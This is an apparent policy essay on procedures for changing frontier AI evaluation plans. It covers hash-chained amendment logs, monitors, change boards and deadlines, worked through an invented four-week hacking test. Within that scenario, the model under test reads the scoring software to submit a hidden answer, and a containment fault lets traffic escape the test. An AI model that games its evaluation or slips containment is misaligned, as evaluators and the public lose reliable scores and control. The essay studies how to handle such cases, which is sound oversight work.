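### Weakened promises in AI safety frameworks

An outsider could hardly repeat COMPare for frontier AI tests, because developers and institutes rarely publish their evaluation plans. Published results are often incomplete too. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in its collection lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

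Companies publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare one version with the next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some commitments weaker or vaguer.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
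|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts will test the safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | The company will notify law enforcement immediately | The company "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for speeding up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | A threshold relative to "historical rates", with no figure |
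| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" oversees them |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that a company may simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice, or may have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed. Without a log that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is an improvement or a retreat.

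Anthropic handled a bigger change more openly. When version 3 of its framework dropped the company's commitments to pause unilaterally, Anthropic published extensive reasoning for the decision. This let critics argue with the reasons, although Anthropic still weakened its promise. Likewise, a developer that keeps a change log could still propose a bad change to a test.

### What a hash and 147 amendments can prove

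A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, and changing even one character gives a different fingerprint. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used hashes to lock the plans for a study of whether AI models could work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, such as one where a steady push produces steady speed instead of acceleration.

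Before each round, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into one file and recorded its hash. Whenever someone tried to save a change to the project, software recalculated the hash and blocked the change if it didn't match the recorded one. When a plan turned out to have a flaw, Zhang's rule was to write a new version with its own hash, flag the difference and leave the old version in place.

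The hash lets a reader confirm that the criteria for a round are still the ones Zhang locked, but not that Zhang wrote them without knowing any relevant results. For two of the three worlds, the main results come from a second locked round. Its prompt included an extra paragraph that asked for the smallest possible set of rules, and more attempts passed than in the first round. Zhang reports both rounds, so this isn't misconduct. But someone who checked only the second plan's hash would see that it matched and wouldn't learn that there had been a first round.

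Zhang also calls preregistration "a floor and not a ceiling", because people or models still have to interpret locked criteria. Two AI judges scored every answer, and in all three worlds they disagreed on more than a quarter of their verdicts. At that level of disagreement, Zhang's plan required a person to settle the disputed cases.

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) kept a much longer record in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, which studies how the ranking of AI systems can change when researchers alter the scoring but not the systems' answers. In one comparison, a system that led under the original answer key was roughly level with its rival under a corrected one.

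Their log contains 147 timestamped amendments, plus a sheet that summarises each in a line. They kept predictions that failed, and they marked choices they had made after freezing the plan on October 3, 2026. One was the margin within which they would call two methods equivalent, a choice that can decide a result.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge the log's limits. Readers have to take the team's word for the dates. The team rebuilt the project's history to remove their email addresses, so readers can't use it to confirm when each change was made, and amendments 25 to 58 have no individual hashes. The team deposited a copy of the log in Zenodo, a public research archive, so readers can check that nobody has altered it since then, but not that amendment 30 was written before the team saw the results it affected.

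Anyone who controls an entire record can rewrite it and calculate new hashes to match. To prove a date, the parties to an AI test would have to send the hash to an outsider at the time. They should also chain the entries together, so that each hash covers the one before:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the function that calculates the fingerprint, or hash. If someone later alters or deletes entry 3, every hash from that point on will differ from the outsider's copy. Even a perfect chain can't reveal a change that nobody logged, or a false statement about who had seen the results.

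### The fields of a usable record

The example below comes from the invented hacking test. On day 10, the daily check shows that the known solution to network 14 no longer works.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | The exact wording or file version in force | Network 14, version 1.0 |
| New text | The exact replacement | Network 14, version 1.1: the file server accepts the password stored on the mail server. Nothing else changes |
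| Proposer | Name, job and employer | An engineer at the institute who reads transcripts |
| Reason | Evidence that someone else could check | The known solution failed in the daily check and twice more on fresh copies. A wrong setting had locked the account |
| Results already seen, and by whom | The kind of results each person has seen, but not what they showed | Proposer: transcripts for network 14, but not the total score. Decision-maker: none. Developer's representative: none from the institute, but some from the company's own hacking tests |
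| Expected direction of effect | Up, down, none or unknown, with a reason | Up or none, because nobody could solve the old version |
| Tests to rerun | Which tests, and how long they will take | All 10 attempts on network 14, about 14 hours |
| Decision | The outcome, who decided and under which rule | A second engineer, who did not build the network, approves the repair under the faulty-task rule |
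| Dissent | Any objection, in the objector's own words | Developer's representative: "The network was faulty, but I would leave it out and save the time" |
| Times | When the request and the decision were made | Request: day 10, 09:20. Decision: day 10, 12:45 |

Once the rerun is finished, staff should add a new entry with the scores before and after, rather than edit the old one. The developer shouldn't see the scores until testing ends.

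The exact old and new text matters because Claesen and colleagues often struggled to match papers with their plans when the two used different terms for the same thing. The field for results already seen would have filled the gap in Zhang's hashes, since the second plan's entry would have mentioned the first round.

Recording which side each change was expected to favour lets an auditor look for a pattern across tests. If eight disputed changes were each equally likely to favour either side, the chance that all eight would favour the developer would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. Fixes to real faults can also all favour one side, so such a pattern would be a reason to read the eight entries closely but wouldn't prove bias.

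Software can enforce part of the log. Before each run, the harness could calculate the hash of its tasks and settings and start only if they match the latest approved version. This would catch an unrecorded edit to a network but miss an unrecorded decision to count refusals differently, so someone from outside both organisations should compare the final report with the plan and the log before publication. One working day seems a reasonable allowance, based on the hours COMPare needed for each trial.

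### Keeping a log of a secret test

A full log may be too sensitive to publish, especially if it reveals how a company's safeguards work. The parties can restrict access to the full log and publish a summary and the full log's hash, so the public still has something to check.

For network 14, the public summary might read: "On day 10 the institute repaired one faulty task and repeated all ten attempts. The repair could not lower the score. The developer would have left the task out." An attacker would learn almost nothing from this. If even that is too much to reveal about a classified test, the agency could publish only the number of changes, the direction each was expected to move the score, how many were disputed and whether the people who decided on them had seen results.

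If a log entry is short and predictable, an outsider could guess its wording, calculate the hash of each guess and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to each entry, and keeping it secret, prevents this. Publishing a hash only when something changes would also reveal that a change had just been made, so the log's keeper should add a dated line and publish a hash every evening, whether or not anyone has requested a change.

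A published hash is of little use if nobody outside the test can open the log. Someone with the right clearance or confidentiality agreement has to read it, recalculate the hashes and confirm that the summary is fair. For a commercial test, this could be one of the referees. For a classified test, it should be a cleared official from outside the agency that ran it.

### Who holds the log and when to release it

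The board's secretary can write the entries, but neither the developer nor the institute should have the only copy. The developer has a product to sell, and the institute may be embarrassed by its own broken tasks. The medical journals had a similar conflict of interest when they ruled on complaints about papers they had published. The university or professional society that keeps the list of referees could also hold a copy of the log, sent to it every evening with the hash. It should be able to attach a correction within a few days, without the developer's or the institute's consent.

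During the test, both sides should see each entry the day it is made, except anything that reveals scores. The outside reader should get the complete log on day 28, when the findings are due. The summary should come out with the findings on day 35, even if the developer or the institute abandons the test, so that neither can hide an awkward record by withdrawing.

Publication of the full log can wait until the institute retires the tasks. A fixed deadline, perhaps a year after the model's release, would prevent indefinite delay, and anyone who wanted to keep a passage secret for longer would have to explain why in writing. Some details of biological tests may never be safe to publish.

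Readers will also have to get used to long logs. If journalists treat 12 recorded changes as a scandal, staff will learn to record fewer. Only two of the 27 psychology studies that Claesen and colleagues could check had followed their plans completely, and most of the 27 were probably simpler than a four-week test of a new AI model. An empty log at the end of such a test is more likely to mean that someone failed to keep it than that nothing changed.

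## The three arrangements applied to a four-week and a one-week test

Suppose eight changes come up during the invented hacking test, in which the developer's claim fails if the model solves at least 5 of 20 simulated networks. If we assume how long each decision takes, we can calculate how much testing time a change board, an independent monitor and pre-agreed rules would each use.

The four-week test has 20 working days. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats that length as enough for most tests. miclchen quotes AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, which calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. The one-week test has five, which is closer to what many testers have had.

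Ten attempts at one network take about 14 hours, so running all 20 networks one after another takes 12 days. In the one-week test, the institute runs four networks at a time and finishes in about three days. This needs more computing power, but under the Code, developers should give testers enough for parallel runs and reruns.

### The eight changes

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint | The developer announces that it will release a later version of the model |
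| Harness fault | The harness cuts off every command after 60 seconds, so the model can't finish slow scans |
| Exploitation of the test | On one network, the model reads the scoring software and submits the answer it finds there |
| Refusals | The model declines most of its attempts on two networks |
| Scoring error | After seeing the results, the institute finds that the scoring software rejected a correct answer because the model had put quotation marks around it |
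| Dropping a test | The developer asks to drop network 9, which resembles a public exercise that the model may have met in training |
| Adding a test | The institute asks to add a larger network, because the model did better than expected |
| Containment fault | At 3 am, security software detects traffic leaving the test |

This comparison assumes that a board takes two working days to decide a request, a monitor takes half a day, and a rule takes no time. It also assumes that requests arrive one at a time and that all testing stops until someone decides. The decision times are guesses, though the board's two days match the 48 hours that the US defence handbook allows for an emergency.

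### How much of each window goes on approvals

The time lost is the number of changes that wait for a decision multiplied by the time each decision takes. In the combined arrangements below, rules settle the checkpoint, the harness fault, the exploitation and the refusals, and the containment stop takes effect at once. Only the contested changes wait for a decision, namely the scoring error and the requests to drop and add a test.

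| Arrangement | Changes that wait | Working days lost | Share of 20 days | Share of 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board decides everything | 8 | 16 | 80% | 320% |
| Monitor decides everything | 8 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| Rules, with a board for contested changes | 3 | 6 | 30% | 120% |
| Rules, with a monitor for contested changes | 3 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 30% |
| Rules alone | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A board that decided every request would leave four days for testing in the four-week window. In the one-week window, it would still be working through requests more than two weeks after the findings were due.

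The delays are harder to absorb than these percentages suggest, because the institute needs much of each window for the tests themselves. In the four-week test, 12 days of runs and two days of writing leave 14 calendar days, or ten working days. Six days of board decisions would leave four days for repairs and reruns. In the one-week test, three days of runs and half a day of writing leave a day and a half. A monitor's decisions on the contested changes would take up all of that time, so the institute would have to cut another test to rerun anything.

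The assumption that testing stops during every approval also hides a danger. If a board had to approve the containment stop, the model could keep running with a way out of the test until the board met.

### How the result depends on the assumptions

The figures below are working days lost.

| Assumption | Board, everything | Monitor, everything | Rules and board | Rules and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
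| As above | 16 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| The board takes one day | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The monitor takes one day | 16 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Each approval stops only a quarter of the work | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Each rule takes two hours to apply, with testing stopped | 16 | 4 | 7 | 2.5 |
| The rules settle only two of the four events they should | 16 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Restarting after the containment fault needs approval too | 18 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 |

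Rules with a monitor lose the least time in every row because this arrangement combines the fewest decisions with the faster decision-maker. A monitor who makes all eight decisions takes less time than a board that makes only the three contested ones, as long as the monitor answers within three quarters of a day. An institute that can find a quick monitor but has no time to write good rules would therefore do better than one with good rules and a slow board.

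How much of the work stops matters as much as who decides. If the institute can carry on with most of the networks while a request is pending, it would lose only four days even if a board decided every request. This wouldn't help much with a harness fault, which affects every network at once. Taking up all three contested changes at one board meeting would also reduce the loss from six days to two.

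Eight changes may be too many to assume for a five-day test. If the number of changes were proportional to the length of the test, there would be two, and the shares would be the same as in the four-week test: 80% for a board and 20% for a monitor. But some faults show up on the first day however long the test lasts, so the real number is probably between two and eight.

The institute can find some of those faults before the window opens. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to start with small runs and alternate them with larger ones until they trust the set-up. It also suggests comparing early scores with the developer's own, since a large gap may mean the provider is serving the model badly. The institute could do the small runs on the developer's previous model a week early, and would probably notice that its harness cut off slow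 commands. The developer can also help, as OpenAI did when it gave METR (2026) a guide to setting up its harness for the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How each arrangement handles the contested changes

The scoring software counts 4 networks as solved, including network 9. Correcting the scoring error would raise that count by one, while dropping network 9 would lower it by one. If network 9 were dropped, the developer's claim would fail if the model solved at least a quarter of the remaining 19 networks, which still means 5.

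| | Keep network 9 | Drop network 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the scoring as it is | 4 of 20: the claim survives | 3 of 19: the claim survives |
| Correct the scoring | 5 of 20: the claim fails | 4 of 19: the claim survives |

The claim fails in only one of the four cases, so the developer needs to win just one of the two arguments.

With rules alone, the original plan stands and the report states its limitations. Network 9 stays in, with a note that the model may have seen something similar. This is a good outcome, because nobody can remove an inconvenient test. The institute can't add the larger network, so the report says the findings don't cover networks of that size. The public learns less than it might have, but the score isn't biased.

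The scoring error turns out badly if the plan names a particular version of the scoring software, because the official score then stays at 4 and the claim stands. Most readers would see only the score and the claim, although a note further down would explain that the model had found the hidden string on a fifth network. The parties could prevent this by adding a sentence to the plan that makes its written definition of success override the software. Other scoring errors, such as a mistake in the definition itself, will be harder to foresee.

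A board would probably deadlock, because the developer's members can guess that a correction could only hurt them, and the institute's members have little reason to give up a network. If each of the three requests took the board two working days, ended in a tie and then went to an outsider for half a day, the total would be 7.5 working days, or 150% of the one-week window.

A monitor who hasn't seen the results could ask the institute to rescore all 200 attempts with the corrected software, which neither side proposed. The institute found the scoring error among the model's failures, and rescoring the recorded successes too would catch any error in the model's favour. This would take minutes. Suppose the rescoring finds one more solved network and no false successes, so the score is now 5.

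For network 9, the monitor could ask the developer for evidence. If the training data contained the network's actual solution, that would be a good reason to leave the network out. A general resemblance is a weaker reason, because a criminal using the model would also benefit from what it learned about similar networks. In this example the developer can show only a resemblance, so the network stays in and the claim fails.

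In the four-week test, the monitor could let the institute run the larger network and report the result separately, without counting it towards the score. The institute could then follow up a surprising result without changing the test used to judge the claim. The one-week test leaves no time to run the larger network, so the monitor should refuse.

### A combined process

The following proposal assigns each kind of change to whoever can decide on it fastest without an obvious bias. Nobody has tried the whole proposal, and its deadlines are starting points for negotiation.

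Anyone working on the test at either organisation may draft a change request, and one named person on each side files it. The time limit starts only once the request contains the exact old and new wording and a list of who has seen which results. The monitor may not propose changes, because they would then be judging their own ideas.

The monitor is the two-person panel proposed earlier, in which only the member who watches for danger sees the results. The Code defines an independent evaluator as someone with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The monitor should be independent of both the developer and the institute in these ways.

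| Kind of change | Who decides | Deadline in a four-week test | Deadline in a one-week test | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event that a rule covers | A results-blind engineer at the institute | 4 hours | 2 hours | The monitor applies the rule |
| A contested repair or correction that leaves the old score available | The results-blind monitor | 4 hours | 2 hours | Approved, and the institute reports both scores |
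| Adding or dropping a test, or discarding results | The results-blind monitor | 4 hours | 2 hours | Refused, and the old plan stands |
| A checkpoint or timetable question that no rule covers, or a restart after a stop | The change board | 8 hours | 4 hours | The monitor decides within another 4 or 2 hours |
| Danger to people or outside systems | Whoever notices it | At once | At once | The test stays stopped |

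If the default produces two scores on opposite sides of the threshold, the claim is unsettled, and the developer applies the same safeguards as if the claim had failed. When an engineer applies a rule, the other side has one working day to object, or four hours in a one-week test, and the monitor settles any dispute.

With eight-hour working days, the monitor would spend 1.5 days on the three contested changes in the four-week test. The board would take another day to approve a restart, bringing the total to 2.5 days, or 12.5% of the window. In the one-week test, the shorter deadlines reduce the total to 1.25 days, or 25% of the window, which leaves a quarter of a day spare.

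These deadlines work only if someone is awake to respond. When it is 9 am in London, it is usually 1 am in San Francisco. If a British institute sent a request with a four-hour deadline at the start of its day, the deadline would pass before the Californian developer's staff got up, and the default would apply before they had a chance to answer. Each side should therefore have someone on duty during the other's working day. The monitor's deputies could also live in different time zones.

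### Stopping and restarting

Anyone at the developer or the institute, or either member of the monitor, may stop the test. They should record the reason within an hour of stopping it and face no penalty for an honest false alarm.

The parties should write the conditions for restarting before they begin. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, shows the risk of not doing so. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the company should halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The post calls this circular because OpenAI has never published the standard, so outsiders learn nothing even if the company follows its process perfectly.

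In the hacking test, the conditions could be that the institute has closed the route, that a harmless program can no longer escape through it, and that an engineer who didn't build the test has confirmed both. The board would then mainly have to decide how to make up the lost time.

### When the plan closes to changes

Each kind of change needs its own closing time, which depends on how long the institute would take to carry it out.

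| Change | Last moment in a four-week test | Last moment in a one-week test |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Day 12 | 9 am on Tuesday |
| Added test | Day 19 | Before the window opens |
| Repair of one network | Evening of day 25 | Thursday evening |
| Scoring correction that needs no rerun | Day 27 | Midday on Friday |

In the one-week test, if the checkpoint arrives by Tuesday morning, the institute has just enough time to run all 20 networks by Friday morning. It would have to skip the two-day comparison with the old version and couldn't repeat anything that went wrong. A repair approved on Thursday evening needs 14 hours of runs, which would also end on Friday morning.

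### When the release date must move

The developer should agree in the plan to postpone the release in three situations. First, if it provides access or a version without refusal training two days late, the testing window and the release should both move by two days. Second, if it wants to release a checkpoint that missed the closing time and did markedly better on the short hacking tasks, the release should wait until the institute has tested that version on the networks. Third, if a containment fault let the model reach outside systems, the release should wait until the parties know what it did there.

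Delays that the institute causes wouldn't move the release. Otherwise, an institute that had built faulty networks could repair them at the developer's expense.

The parties also need to agree on when the testing window began and which version it covers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule for companies' own use of their models. A developer would file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first, before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. An evaluation plan could likewise start the window once the developer has filed the hash and the institute has working access.

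Applied strictly, this would restart the window for every small update, so the combined process compares versions on short tasks first. annawang also allows an emergency exception in which the auditor could clear one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly trained one could counter. The exception would be worth copying if the early release covered only that use.

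### How to publish a disagreement

When the two sides still disagree at the end, the summary on release day should give the monitor's ruling, each side's reasons in its own words, and the score under each position. For the invented test it might read:

"The model solved 5 of 20 networks, so the developer's claim failed. The developer believes network 9 should not count because the model may have seen a similar exercise. Without it, the score would be 4 of 19, and the claim would have held."

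Evaluators already publish disagreements with developers. In May 2026, METR wrote that an Anthropic report on automated AI research did not "adequately" support its conclusion. METR gave detailed reasons, including the size and wording of a staff survey, so readers could judge the criticism for themselves.

The institute needs a written agreement giving it this right before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer may be able to block some conclusions, as OpenAI legally could when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the combined process, the developer would have one working day to ask for the removal of trade secrets or details that could help an attacker. It couldn't remove the score, the ruling or the fact that the two sides disagreed.

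### What a developer might object to

A developer might object that the process lets outsiders delay its launch while competitors that refuse outside testing go ahead. It can usually avoid such a delay by answering on time and settling on a checkpoint early. After a containment fault, however, the release would have to wait even if the institute's own mistake had let the model out. The parties could limit that delay to five working days unless they find that the model caused harm. A developer that accepts these terms still takes a commercial risk that its rivals do not, and only a rule that applied to all developers would remove it.

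AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* also warns, on safety grounds, against postponing a release unless the company delays development and internal use too. A company that can't yet sell a model may still use it to build the next one, out of public view. This is a serious objection to delays of several months. The combined process would usually delay a release by days, although a full rerun on a late checkpoint would take about two weeks. During a longer delay, the developer could agree to use the model only for safety testing, as annawang proposes.

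Finally, a developer may doubt that an outside monitor can make a sound technical decision in four hours without knowing the results. The monitor will sometimes be wrong, but the ruling affects only how the institute reports the test, and the report shows the developer's objection and the alternative score beside the ruling. The developer still decides whether to release the model, subject to its commitments on dates and safeguards.

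### What an institute might object to

The institute would worry most that it can't enforce any of this. A reader commenting on METR's assessment of four developers wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." A developer that dislikes a ruling can choose not to invite the institute next time, and a government can interfere too. By mid-October 2026, the White House had reversed its request that companies withhold new models from AISI, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal was good news for AISI, but it showed that AISI's access could depend on decisions in another country.

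The combined process makes pressure easier to see but doesn't solve this problem. The log would record who withdrew and after which ruling, and the summary would be published even if one side left. A developer could also write the process into its published safety framework, which it would then have to follow in California, but it might still prefer an institute that asked for less.

Staffing is also difficult. The institute needs two transcript reviewers, a results-blind engineer and two board members, or five people before it names any deputies. A small institute could borrow reviewers from another one if the developer cleared them in advance. If it can't, it should run fewer tests and staff them properly rather than let people who know the results approve their own repairs.

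An institute might also fear that a formal process would give a rushed test more authority than it deserves. That is a good reason to claim less from a one-week test. Charnock and colleagues think that short access still lets testers find obvious weaknesses but gives them little confidence about what a model can do at its best. The French institute INESIA, in an article that UK AISI summarises, advises testers with limited resources to work out first which results would matter to a decision. With five days, the institute could run the networks most likely to reveal a dangerous ability and report any that the model solves. If the model solved 5 of them, the developer's claim would fail, whichever networks the institute had left out. If it solved fewer, the institute should report that it did not have time to settle the claim.
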